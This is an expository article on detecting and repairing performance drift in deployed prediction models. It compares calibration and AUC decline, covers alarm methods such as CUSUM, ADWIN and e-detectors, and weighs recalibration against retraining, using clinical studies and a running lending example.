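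A model's AUC and observed-to-expected ratio can both change greatly when it moves to a new site. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. At a new site, one could expect an AUC from 0.63 to 0.87 and an observed-to-expected ratio from 0.23 to 1.89.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

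| System | AUC before deployment | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

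In Systems A and B, calibration worsened before discrimination, as predicted. Their calibration slopes fell clearly within six months, when the AUC had dropped by only 0.01, and the AUC declined further later. System D is the exception. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the confidence interval for its slope (0.88 to 1.02) still included 1. Its calibration intercept had also fallen slightly below zero, however, so calibration and discrimination seem to have worsened together, rather than discrimination first.

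Kopanitsa links the larger fall in system D's AUC to changes in the imaging workflow. Van Calster and colleagues describe another imaging model, a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUC of a model that relies on such hospital factors could fall sharply when a hospital buys new scanners or changes how it orders scans.

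Clinicians were using the outputs of systems A and B, so part of the decline could reflect treatment that prevented the predicted events. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but can't separate it from real decay. The study also comes from a single author and organisation, so the order of failure it reports needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

A much larger study of heart surgery can't settle the order in which metrics decline, because its main result averages five of them. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used 227,087 operations from 42 UK hospitals. They trained five machine learning models on data from 2012 to 2016, then tested them and EuroSCORE II on data from 2017 to 2019. Every model got worse on at least three of the five metrics, which include the AUC, the ECE and net benefit, but a fall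 in the average could come from any of them. A reviewer objected in *Peer Review of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction”* that the five measure entirely different aspects of performance.

### Why prognostic models lost their calibration

Most of these models are prognostic, so by the causal argument a new mix of patients should have changed their AUC but not their calibration. In EuroSCORE and the veterans' models, calibration changed but AUC did not.

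The results are consistent with the argument, which applies only if the risk for a given patient stays the same. Over ten years of heart surgery, that risk clearly changed. Better care for nearly everyone lowers risk almost uniformly, which mainly affects calibration. Miscalibration in a prognostic model is therefore a sign that similar patients may now face a different risk. If the model was accurate for each kind of patient, a change in the mix of patients alone can't explain the miscalibration.

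The veterans' mortality models lost some calibration because the mix of patients changed, which suggests that they were wrong for some groups from the start. In Kopanitsa's study, falling calibration slopes were associated much more with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. Changes in how staff record diagnoses can also alter a patient's apparent risk, as Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect.

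Comparing predicted and observed rates within groups of similar patients can help narrow down the cause. The Dutch study did this by type of operation and found that EuroSCORE II overestimated deaths for every major type, so a shift from one type to another can't be the main reason for its errors. If the predictions had been right within each group in earlier years and were wrong in all of them now, the most likely cause would be a real change in risk or recording.

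The German models fit the causal argument less well. The researchers didn't know when each illness began, so they evaluated predictions at the end of the hospital stay, when the records could already contain signs of the illness. That makes the models partly diagnostic, so under the argument their AUC should be stable. A changed base rate should also have caused the calibration shift, but the sepsis rate at the community hospital hardly changed between 2018 and 2021.

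### Biases in the evidence

In the two longest studies, calibration failed, but the AUC had still not declined when the data ended after nine or ten years. These studies are therefore better evidence that calibration can fail alone than that it fails first. EuroSCORE was already overestimating deaths in 2001, so its records don't include the start of the problem. Of these studies, only Kopanitsa's measured both metrics from deployment onwards and found one declining before the other.

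Changes in the two metrics are also hard to compare because they use different scales. A fall of 0.13 in calibration slope is not obviously worse than a fall of 0.01 in AUC. Converting both into losses of skill or net benefit would make the comparison fairer, but these studies mostly report the two metrics separately. "Stable" often means only that a test found no significant change in AUC, and such tests can miss small declines.

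Most of the research is retrospective. The veterans' and German studies applied models to old records, so the predictions could not affect anyone's treatment. That design makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the effects of clinicians acting on scores and many of the data faults that occur in live systems.

Selective reporting could bias the evidence in either direction. Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals that require external validation may encourage researchers to report one favourable result from a single setting. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review which found that studies of machine learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration. Many calibration failures may therefore have gone unmeasured. On the other hand, if a model stops ranking patients well, the hospital may withdraw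 it too soon for a ten-year study to include it.

The outcomes in the longest studies also became rarer, so the models overestimated risk. The same kind of model would underestimate risk if an illness became more common or care got worse.

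## Setting alarms, with and without outcome labels

The hospital studies looked back over years of complete records, but a team with a live model has to decide whether the latest figures are bad enough to act on each time outcomes arrive. An alarm is a rule, set in advance, for making that decision. To build one, the team chooses a reference period when the model was working well, a window of recent cases, and a threshold for how much the metric can differ between them. These choices determine how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong (the false-alarm rate) and how many cases go by between a real change and the alarm (the detection delay).

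Take the lender after defaults have halved. Among 1,000 finished loans, the model's scores imply 175 defaults. If the model were calibrated, the actual number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(850 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 10.6. Only 100 borrowers default, so the gap is about seven standard deviations. (It is about eight if measured against the variation at the new default rate.)

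A much smaller window would work. The expected gap grows in proportion to the number of loans, n, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The expected gap reaches three standard deviations when 0.075n = 3 × 0.335 × √n, which gives n = 180. With 180 loans, the actual gap would still fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. For a 90% chance of an alarm, the lender needs about 330 loans.

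### Why calibration can be the faster alarm

With 1,000 loans, a 0.03 fall in AUC is about one standard error. For that fall to reach three standard errors, the lender would need about 6,250 loans, roughly 35 times as many as for the calibration gap.

The AUC is noisy here because there are only 100 defaults, which account for almost all of its uncertainty. The lender also has to compare it with its value at launch, which has its own sampling error. The mean prediction can be compared directly with the current default rate, so no launch value is needed.

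Data from US veterans' hospitals show the same difference at a larger scale. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used about 34,500 operations from 2013 to test a model that predicts readmission after surgery. The 95% margin of error was about ±0.009 for the AUC (0.760) and about ±3% for the observed-to-expected ratio (0.976). Over the next ten years, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. If the average prediction had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen by more than six times its margin of error. The AUC would have had to fall by about 0.055 to match that multiple of its own margin.

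Calibration metrics detect some types of change sooner than the AUC does, but not all. When the predictors weakened in the running example, the AUC fell by 0.125, a drop that would reach three standard errors after a little under 200 loans. The calibration slope would need about as many. The mean prediction would never reach the threshold, because it still matched the default rate.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

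A p-value threshold of 5% means that a healthy model fails the test 5% of the time, which is a reasonable risk for one test. But a team that tests a new batch every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Tracking several metrics in several subgroups raises that chance further.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated testing when each test uses all the data collected so far instead of a fresh batch. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 25% after twenty, and it keeps rising towards 100%. This is because the gap between predictions and outcomes, measured in standard deviations, fluctuates randomly even when the model hasn't degraded, and it will eventually cross any fixed limit.

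A stricter limit makes false alarms rarer, but the chance of having had one still grows with each batch. With a limit of three standard deviations in one direction, the chance of a false alarm in a year of weekly batches is about 7%. The calculation above that gave 180 loans also assumes a single planned test. A lender that recalculated the gap after every loan would get far more false alarms than a single test at the same limit would produce.

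For this reason, engineers usually describe an alarm by its average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The false-alarm rate is 1 divided by this number.

### CUSUM

The simplest alarm of this kind is the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. If the lender checks batches of 100 loans and uses a limit of three standard deviations, a calibrated model would set off the alarm about once in 740 batches, or 74,000 loans. After defaults halve, the average gap in a batch is about 2.2 standard deviations, and only about 18% of batches cross the limit. Detection takes about 560 loans on average because the chart does not carry over evidence from batches that fall just short of the limit.

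The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence. The lender first specifies a change to look for, such as a fall in default risk from 10% to 4.7% for the low group and from 60% to 40% for the high group. The procedure then scores each finished loan with the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the loan's outcome after the change divided by its probability before.

| Score | Borrower defaults | Borrower repays |
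|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.75 | +0.06 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | +0.41 |

The lender adds each loan's points to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. While the model is calibrated, loans average −0.035 points, so the total stays near zero. After the change, they average +0.028 points, so the total climbs. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard results for setting that threshold. A threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired average run length is enough to control false alarms. The delay is then roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per observation after the change, and no other procedure is much faster when false alarms are rare. For an average run length of 10,000 loans, the lender would use a threshold of 9.2 and expect a delay of about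 325 loans. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 80 loans to the delay. At the Shewhart chart's run length of 74,000, the CUSUM would detect the change after about 400 loans, compared with 560 for the Shewhart chart.

CUSUM is most useful for small changes. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, which is too little to notice on a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later, but one with a threshold of 1 would raise a false alarm at observation 112.

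The main drawback is that the lender has to specify the change in advance. A CUSUM that uses the points in the table would never detect a rise in defaults, so the lender needs a second one for that. If risk fell by less than expected, the total would climb more slowly or not at all.

### Adaptive windows

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN (adaptive windowing) so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. Users don't need to specify a change to detect or fix a window length. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as each loan's prediction minus its outcome. As values arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the two averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain for parts of that size, it reports a change and drops the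 older part.

The window therefore grows while the data are stable, which makes the estimates more precise, and shrinks after a change. The team can also use the recent cases in the window for a repair. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

In the running example, the average difference between prediction and outcome rises from 0 to 0.075 when defaults halve, and ADWIN would detect this once enough new loans had finished. But ADWIN only detects changes in the average of the number the team gives it. If the predictors weakened instead, errors in the two groups would cancel out and the average would stay at 0.

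Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) note that existing drift detectors miss few real changes but tend to raise many false alarms.

### Tests that stay valid whenever you stop

Some tests let a team check the data after every case and stop at any time. The team can think of such a test as a bet against the model. Suppose the lender starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it after each loan by the probability ratio the CUSUM uses. For a borrower scored 0.6, the lender multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the borrower repays and by 0.67 if the borrower defaults. If the score is right, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1, so the bet is fair. For a borrower scored 0.1, the multipliers are 1.06 and 0.47, which also average 1 if the score is right.

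While the model is calibrated, the bets are fair, so the probability that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the lender plays. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, with no correction needed for how often the lender checks it. If defaults had already halved when the bet began, the stake would reach $20 after about 106 loans on average. Statisticians call a stake like this an e-process.

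The bet works poorly if the change comes late, because the stake shrinks while the model is calibrated. After 1,000 loans from a calibrated model, the stake would typically be so small that the lender would need more than 1,300 loans after the change to reach $20.

The solution is to start a new one-dollar bet with every loan and add up the current values of all the bets. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies such totals, called e-detectors. While nothing has changed, the total's expected value is at most the number of observations so far, even if the team uses the data to decide when to stop. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 loans.

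Ramdas shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms, which the average run length alone does not. For example, a rule that raises an alarm on the first loan half the time and otherwise waits about 20,000 loans has an average run length of 10,000, but it is too unreliable to use. With an e-detector and a threshold of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm within the first t loans is at most t/10,000, or 5% for the first 500. The lender's CUSUM has the same guarantee, because its total is the logarithm of the largest single stake, which can't exceed the sum of all the stakes.

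If outcomes arrive irregularly, the limit on false alarms can be based on the number of labelled cases instead of the number of days. A month with few finished loans then uses little of the allowance.

These guarantees apply only to the hypothesis being tested, which here is perfect calibration. If a model's predictions were half a percentage point too high on average, the gap would reach three standard deviations after about 43,000 loans, even if the error was too small to matter. A large lender should therefore test whether the error exceeds a tolerance it has chosen in advance.

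The calculations also assume that borrowers' outcomes are independent. In a local recession, many borrowers default together, so the default rate varies more than the formula predicts and false alarms become more common. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that independence is hard to justify for language models, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and each response can affect the next. It suggests scoring each interaction, for example on calibration or human corrections, and looking for changes in the scores over time with methods that allow for dependence.

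### A calibration alarm for surgery

Davis and colleagues combined ADWIN with a continually updated calibration curve. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then simulated ten years of monitoring on about 1.57 million later operations.

The detector works in three steps:

1. After each outcome, it slightly adjusts a logistic calibration curve so that the curve reflects recent cases. This is the same kind of curve that gives the calibration intercept and slope.
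2. It compares each new prediction with the curve to estimate how wrong the prediction is. Because it does this at each level of risk, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out as they do in the mean prediction.
3. It passes these errors to a one-sided version of ADWIN, which raises an alarm only if miscalibration increases. The window that ADWIN returns supplies the data for an update.

Over the ten years, the alarms led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. In 2014, the first year after training, the mortality and pneumonia models each needed one and the readmission model needed two. The readmission and pneumonia models each needed two in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates. A fixed annual schedule would have updated each model about ten times, mostly in years when the detector triggered no update, and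 might have been too slow in 2020.

The study shows that the approach can run for a decade on a large stream of cases without constant alarms. It doesn't measure detection delay or false alarms, because nobody knows exactly when real drift began.

It also shows a weakness of monitoring the whole population at once. Women had 9% of the operations, so a problem that affected only them would barely change the overall curve. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men but stayed stable for women. If men had been the 9%, a similar decline could have gone unnoticed. Separate alarms for each group would help, but small groups take longer to produce enough outcomes, and each extra alarm adds more false alarms.

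### A fixed window during the pandemic

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used a simpler rule for a model that predicts whether hospitalised COVID-19 patients will survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, they calculated the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, for the latest 2,000 patients. They updated the model if the ICI was above 0.03.

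They trained the original model on patients from the first weeks of the pandemic in New York. As treatments, variants and vaccination changed, 28-day survival rose from 77% in the early data to 89% among the 25,677 later patients. Without updates, the ICI rose from 0.047 to 0.119, while the AUC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758. An alarm based on the AUC would have gone off only if it were set to respond to a very small drop. The calibration failure mattered in practice because the unchanged model had a negative net benefit over a wide range of decision thresholds.

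Any fixed window delays detection, although Levy and colleagues describe the drift as immediately detected. Suppose the model suddenly becomes wrong by 12 percentage points for every new patient. After one step, new patients make up a quarter of the window, so the ICI is about 0.03, right at the threshold. If the error were 5 points, new patients would have to make up 60% of the window, which takes three steps. At the average rate of admissions in the study, each step took about two weeks. The team then had to wait another 28 days to know who had survived, so even an error as severe as 12 points would take about six weeks to detect.

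A smaller window would respond faster but give noisier estimates. Levy and colleagues chose the window size and threshold by testing which settings kept the model best calibrated, without setting a false-alarm rate. That is reasonable when an alarm leads only to a small automatic correction. If each alarm took a hospital's model out of use, the team would need to know how often a model that had not degraded would exceed the 0.03 threshold.

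### When only a few cases have labels

For some systems, people can create the missing labels by checking a sample of the outputs. For example, a medical expert can judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct, but checking every answer this way is too expensive. A second AI model can label many more answers cheaply, though it makes mistakes.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines labels from a model with labels from experts. Suppose the model labels 20% of 1,500 answers as wrong. Experts check another 100 answers and find 30% wrong, but the model labels only 22% of those 100 as wrong. The model seems to underestimate the error rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 8% = 28%.

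This estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is poor, because the correction removes the model's average error. A better labelling model makes the estimate more precise, since its mistakes vary less. The method can also give the model's labels less weight if they have not matched the human labels well so far.

The monitor tracks the average loss since deployment began, which can be the error rate or the Brier score. It calculates a lower confidence limit for this average that stays valid however often the team looks at it. The alarm goes off when that lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the loss at launch plus a chosen tolerance. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a level set in advance, without assumptions about the accuracy of the labelling model or the type of shift. But the experts must check a random sample, because the correction would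 be wrong if they checked only answers that users had complained about.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from several public benchmarks. Each time step had one answer with a human label and 15 without. They added harder questions from step 200, and the true average error passed the acceptable level at step 280.

| Monitor | Average step at which the alarm went off |
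|---|---|
| Human labels only | About 530 |
| Human labels plus labels from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 |
| Human labels plus labels from Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 |
| Human labels plus labels from GPT-4.1 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came about 170 steps after step 280 instead of 250, which was still long after the problem started. The default setting in the experiments was also fairly lenient, allowing a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter setting would take longer.

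Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. Suppose the error rate jumps by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is 5 points. After 200 healthy steps, the true average takes about 67 more steps to exceed the tolerance. After 3,000 healthy steps, it takes 1,000. Restarting the monitor regularly would avoid this, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

The choice of loss function matters too. When defaults halved in the running example, accuracy rose and the Brier score improved, so an alarm on either metric would never have gone off, even with a label for every loan. To detect that failure, the lender would have to monitor calibration, for example by tracking the average difference between prediction and outcome.

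### Signals that need no labels

Experts can't label a loan that has not yet run its course. If the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, it issues 180 in less than a week, but their outcomes take up to two years to arrive. The difference in detection delay between CUSUM and a Shewhart chart is small compared with that wait, so many teams also monitor signals that are available immediately.

- **Input drift** is a change in the data that the model receives, such as applicants' ages or incomes.
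- **The confidence histogram** shows how often the model gives each score.
- **The histogram of predicted labels** shows how often it makes each decision. It also works for systems, including many language models, that return an answer without a probability.

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a software library for studying shifts in health data, measures input drift with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The same measure works for a histogram of scores.

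After defaults halve, the share of applicants who score 0.6 falls from 20% to 15%. The lender would need about 580 applicants for this drop to reach three standard deviations, more than three times as many as for the calibration gap. But it would know their scores on the day they applied.

The same fall from 20% to 15% would also occur if fewer risky people applied and each group's risk stayed the same. In that case, 17.5% of borrowers would default, as the model predicts, and the model would need no repair. Under label shift, 10% would default and the model would be badly miscalibrated. The histograms are identical in both cases, so no test on them can distinguish the two.

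A larger shift in the histogram doesn't necessarily mean a worse problem, either. When defaults halve, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the old and new scores is only 0.06. In the earlier example of safer applicants, where 5% score 0.6 and the model stays perfectly calibrated, the distance is 0.20. An alarm with a threshold between these values would go off for the calibrated model and miss the miscalibrated one.

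The table shows which signals change in several versions of the running example.

| Change | Inputs | Confidence histogram | Predicted labels | Does calibration fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate halves (label shift) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safer applicants (covariate shift) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The low group shifts towards its riskier members (covariate shift) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
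| A software fault halves every score | No | Yes | Only if scores cross the decision threshold | Yes |
| Predictors weaken, with the same applicants (concept drift) | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows a limit of every label-free method. The deployed model calculates its scores and decisions from the inputs alone. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so do the scores, the decisions and anything else calculated from them. A label-free alarm is then exactly as likely to go off after the concept drift as before it, so it provides no information about the drift. A more sensitive test or more data wouldn't help, and a second model would help only if it had some information about current outcomes.

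Some methods estimate a model's error rate without labels by adding assumptions, for example about how well the deployed model is calibrated. Zhang and colleagues point out that these assumptions are difficult to check and would fail in the situations where an alarm is needed. In their image-classification experiment, the true error passed the acceptable level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a label-free monitor did not raise one during the test.

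Real concept drift often changes the inputs as well, so label-free signals can still give an early warning. The lender could respond to a warning by examining early outcomes, such as missed payments in the first three months, which show how borrowers are behaving long before most defaults occur. But the link between missed payments and default can also change, so the lender still has to check it against loans that have run their full term.

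## Deciding whether to recalibrate, revise or retrain

When outcomes confirm that a model has got worse, the team has to decide how much of it to change. A small adjustment to its predicted probabilities needs little data but corrects only simple errors. Refitting the whole model can correct many more errors, but it discards what the old model learned from earlier cases. If there are too few new cases, the refitted model can perform worse than the old one.

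### From a new intercept to a new model

Medical statisticians order the options by how many numbers the team must estimate from new data. In the table, z is the log-odds that the current model predicts, x₁, x₂ and so on are the model's inputs, and p is its number of coefficients, excluding the intercept.

| Repair | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Rough data needed | Fault it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
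| No change | z | 0 | Only enough to check the model | None, or one too small to matter |
| Intercept | a + z | 1 | 100 to 200 events | Every case's odds are off by the same factor |
| Intercept and slope | a + bz | 2 | Somewhat more | Predictions are also too extreme or too timid |
| Some coefficients | a + bz + c₁x₁ + … for the chosen inputs | 2 plus one per chosen input | More for each chosen input | A few inputs have changed their link to the outcome |
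| All coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ | p + 1 | 30 or more events per coefficient | Many inputs have changed their link to the outcome |

The data requirements vary between models, and these figures come mainly from two studies, one of lung transplants and one of school surveys. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives the formulas for every repair except the partial one. A recent review, *Learning from drops*, includes the partial one.

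Recalibration changes only the intercept and slope. It leaves the AUC unchanged as long as the slope is positive. It also works for random forests and neural networks, which have no short list of coefficients to re-estimate. If recalibration isn't enough for such a model, the team usually has to retrain it.

Machine learning engineers use other names for similar repairs. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the model's scores, which is the same as updating the intercept and slope if the scores are log-odds. Temperature scaling changes only the slope, so it can't move a prediction across 50%. Isotonic regression can correct errors confined to one part of the range, but it needs more data than the other two because it has to estimate a frequency for every bin.

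### Repairing the running example

After defaults halved, the lender's model had a calibration intercept of −0.81 and a slope of 1. Subtracting 0.81 from each predicted log-odds corrects its calibration.

| Old score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New score | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −3.01 | 0.047 | 4.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 40% |

The new probabilities are exactly right, and the AUC is still 0.75. The Brier score falls from 0.0825 to 0.0741. A lender that refuses loans above a 50% risk now approves everyone, which raises its net benefit from −0.03 to 0. Multiplying every probability by 100/175 would also have made the total number of predicted defaults correct, but it would have given the wrong individual probabilities, 5.7% and 34%, because label shift multiplies the odds by a constant, not the probabilities.

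In practice, the lender would have to estimate the 0.81. With 1,000 finished loans, the standard error would be about 0.12, and the corrected probability for the high group would usually fall between 35% and 46%. With 100 loans, the range would be 25% to 58%.

If the lender were sure that only the base rate had changed, it could make the correction without waiting for outcomes. The model gives a score of 0.6 to 60% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers. If 15% of all applicants now score 0.6, the base rate must be 10%. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* describes a method of this kind, Black Box Shift Estimation. But if the share fell only because fewer risky people applied, the correction would miscalibrate a model that was still calibrated.

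Changing only the intercept doesn't help the model whose predictors weakened, where the low group defaults at 15% and the high group at 40%. Its mean prediction already matches the default rate, so the best new intercept is zero. Updating the intercept and slope together gives new log-odds of −0.61 + 0.51z, which changes predictions of 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.6 to 0.40. This restores perfect calibration, but the AUC stays at 0.625 and skill rises only from 0 to 0.06. To rank borrowers better, the lender would need new inputs or better weights on its existing ones.

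Recalibration also fails when cases with the same score need different corrections. In the earlier example, half of the low group stopped defaulting and the other half became twice as risky, so the lender would have to re-estimate the coefficient of an input that distinguishes the two halves.

Vergouwe and colleagues give a real example of an intercept that needed no change. They tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model came from clinical trials in which 24% of patients died, and the test used 822 patients from a European survey in which 34% died. The calibration intercept was −0.01, so the model's inputs had accounted for the higher death rate. But the slope was 1.25, which means the predicted risks varied too little between patients.

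Some coefficients can change without making a refit necessary. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between the earlier and later years. But when a model was tested on later patients, its calibration slope stayed near 1 and only its intercept changed, because the differences in associations partly offset one another.

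### Choosing a repair with closed testing

A refitted model always fits the new sample at least as well as the old one because it has more parameters to adjust. The likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Its statistic is twice the total fall in the log score. In the running example, the new intercept lowers the average log score by 0.028 over 1,000 loans, which gives a statistic of about 57. With one extra parameter, chance would produce a statistic above 3.8 only 5% of the time.

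Testing each repair separately would raise the risk of an unnecessary update. Vergouwe and colleagues control this risk with a closed testing procedure, which compares the fully refitted model with simpler ones in a fixed order:

1. Compare the refitted model with the current one, allowing for p + 1 extra parameters. If the difference is not significant, keep the current model.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the current model plus a new intercept, allowing for p extra parameters. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept.
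3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the current model plus a new intercept and slope, allowing for p − 1 extra parameters. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and slope. If it is significant, adopt the refitted model.

They applied this to a seven-predictor model that identifies slow-growing prostate cancers. These made up 20% of cases in the clinics where the model was developed, but 49% among 278 men whose cancer was found by screening. Refitting the whole model improved the fit far beyond the original (a statistic of 326), but not significantly beyond the original with a new intercept (7.3, p = 0.40), so the procedure updated only the intercept. A full refit would have overfitted, with an expected slope of 0.86 in new patients.

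For the brain injury model, all three tests were significant, so the procedure selected a refit. After correction for overfitting, however, the refit raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85. The tests show whether a refit captures a real difference, but the team still has to judge whether the gain justifies replacing the model.

In simulations where no update was needed, the procedure still recommended one 5% to 8% of the time. That is acceptable for a single decision, but the errors add up if a team runs the procedure every quarter.

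### When refitting makes a model worse

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested quarterly updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model from US patients treated in 2007 to 2009. Using 10,948 patients treated from 2010 to 2015, they then updated the model on each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

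| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept every quarter | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope every quarter | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing every quarter | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit every quarter | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

The original model did worse than a constant forecast of the overall death rate, which would have scored about 0.115. The intercept updates improved the score a little, making the model slightly better than the constant forecast.

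Refitting failed because it had to estimate 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, so the coefficients mostly captured noise. The slope of 0.02 means the predictions were far too extreme. When each refit used the latest eight quarters, with about 480 deaths, its Brier score improved to 0.113 and its slope to 0.76, but it still performed only as well as the intercept updates.

Closed testing also performed badly, although it is meant to prevent overfitting. It selected a full refit in five of the 24 quarters. Each updated model became the starting point for the next quarter, so one bad refit could hurt performance until another update replaced it. With more data per update, closed testing performed almost as well as the recalibration strategies.

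The study also gave the updates an advantage that a live system wouldn't have. One-year deaths in one quarter's patients are not known until a year later, but the study used them to update the models for the next quarter.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how much data each repair needs. Their score uses 14 survey answers to identify US high school students who report a suicide attempt in the past year. They built it on the 2015 survey and repaired it for four later surveys, using samples of 250 to 4,000 students and repeating each repair 50 times. Without repair, the score's AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four surveys.

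With 250 students, of whom only about 19 to 27 reported an attempt, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Updating the intercept gave a better AUC and Brier score than refitting in every repetition. With 1,000 students, updating the intercept brought predictions close to perfect calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. With 2,000 students and roughly 160 to 225 attempts, the intercept update did so in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

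The score needed no repair for the 2021 survey, and updating it there mainly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found the same in a simulation with a constant event rate, where every updating method left calibration further from ideal than not updating did. Routine updates can therefore do harm.

### When retraining pays off

Retraining does better when outcomes are plentiful. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* compared four policies on 1.35 million loans from the online lender LendingClub. All four started with a model trained on loans issued before 2010, and the study evaluated them on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. The figures are averages over those nine years. The study assumed that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1.

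| Policy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 12 |

The triggered policy did nothing when the inputs had barely changed. It recalibrated after a moderate change if the ECE was high, and retrained after a large change. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice, and achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost.

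Its average ECE was higher than the 0.026 of a version with one fewer recalibration, but the study preferred it because its AUC and ECE changed less from year to year. That criterion penalises improvements as well as declines. Yearly recalibration had the largest swings of the four policies, perhaps because each new isotonic curve fitted some of the previous year's noise.

The triggered policy would probably do worse in live use than it did in the study. The study chose the thresholds on the same nine years it used to evaluate the policy, and it assumed that each year's defaults were known in time for the next year's update.

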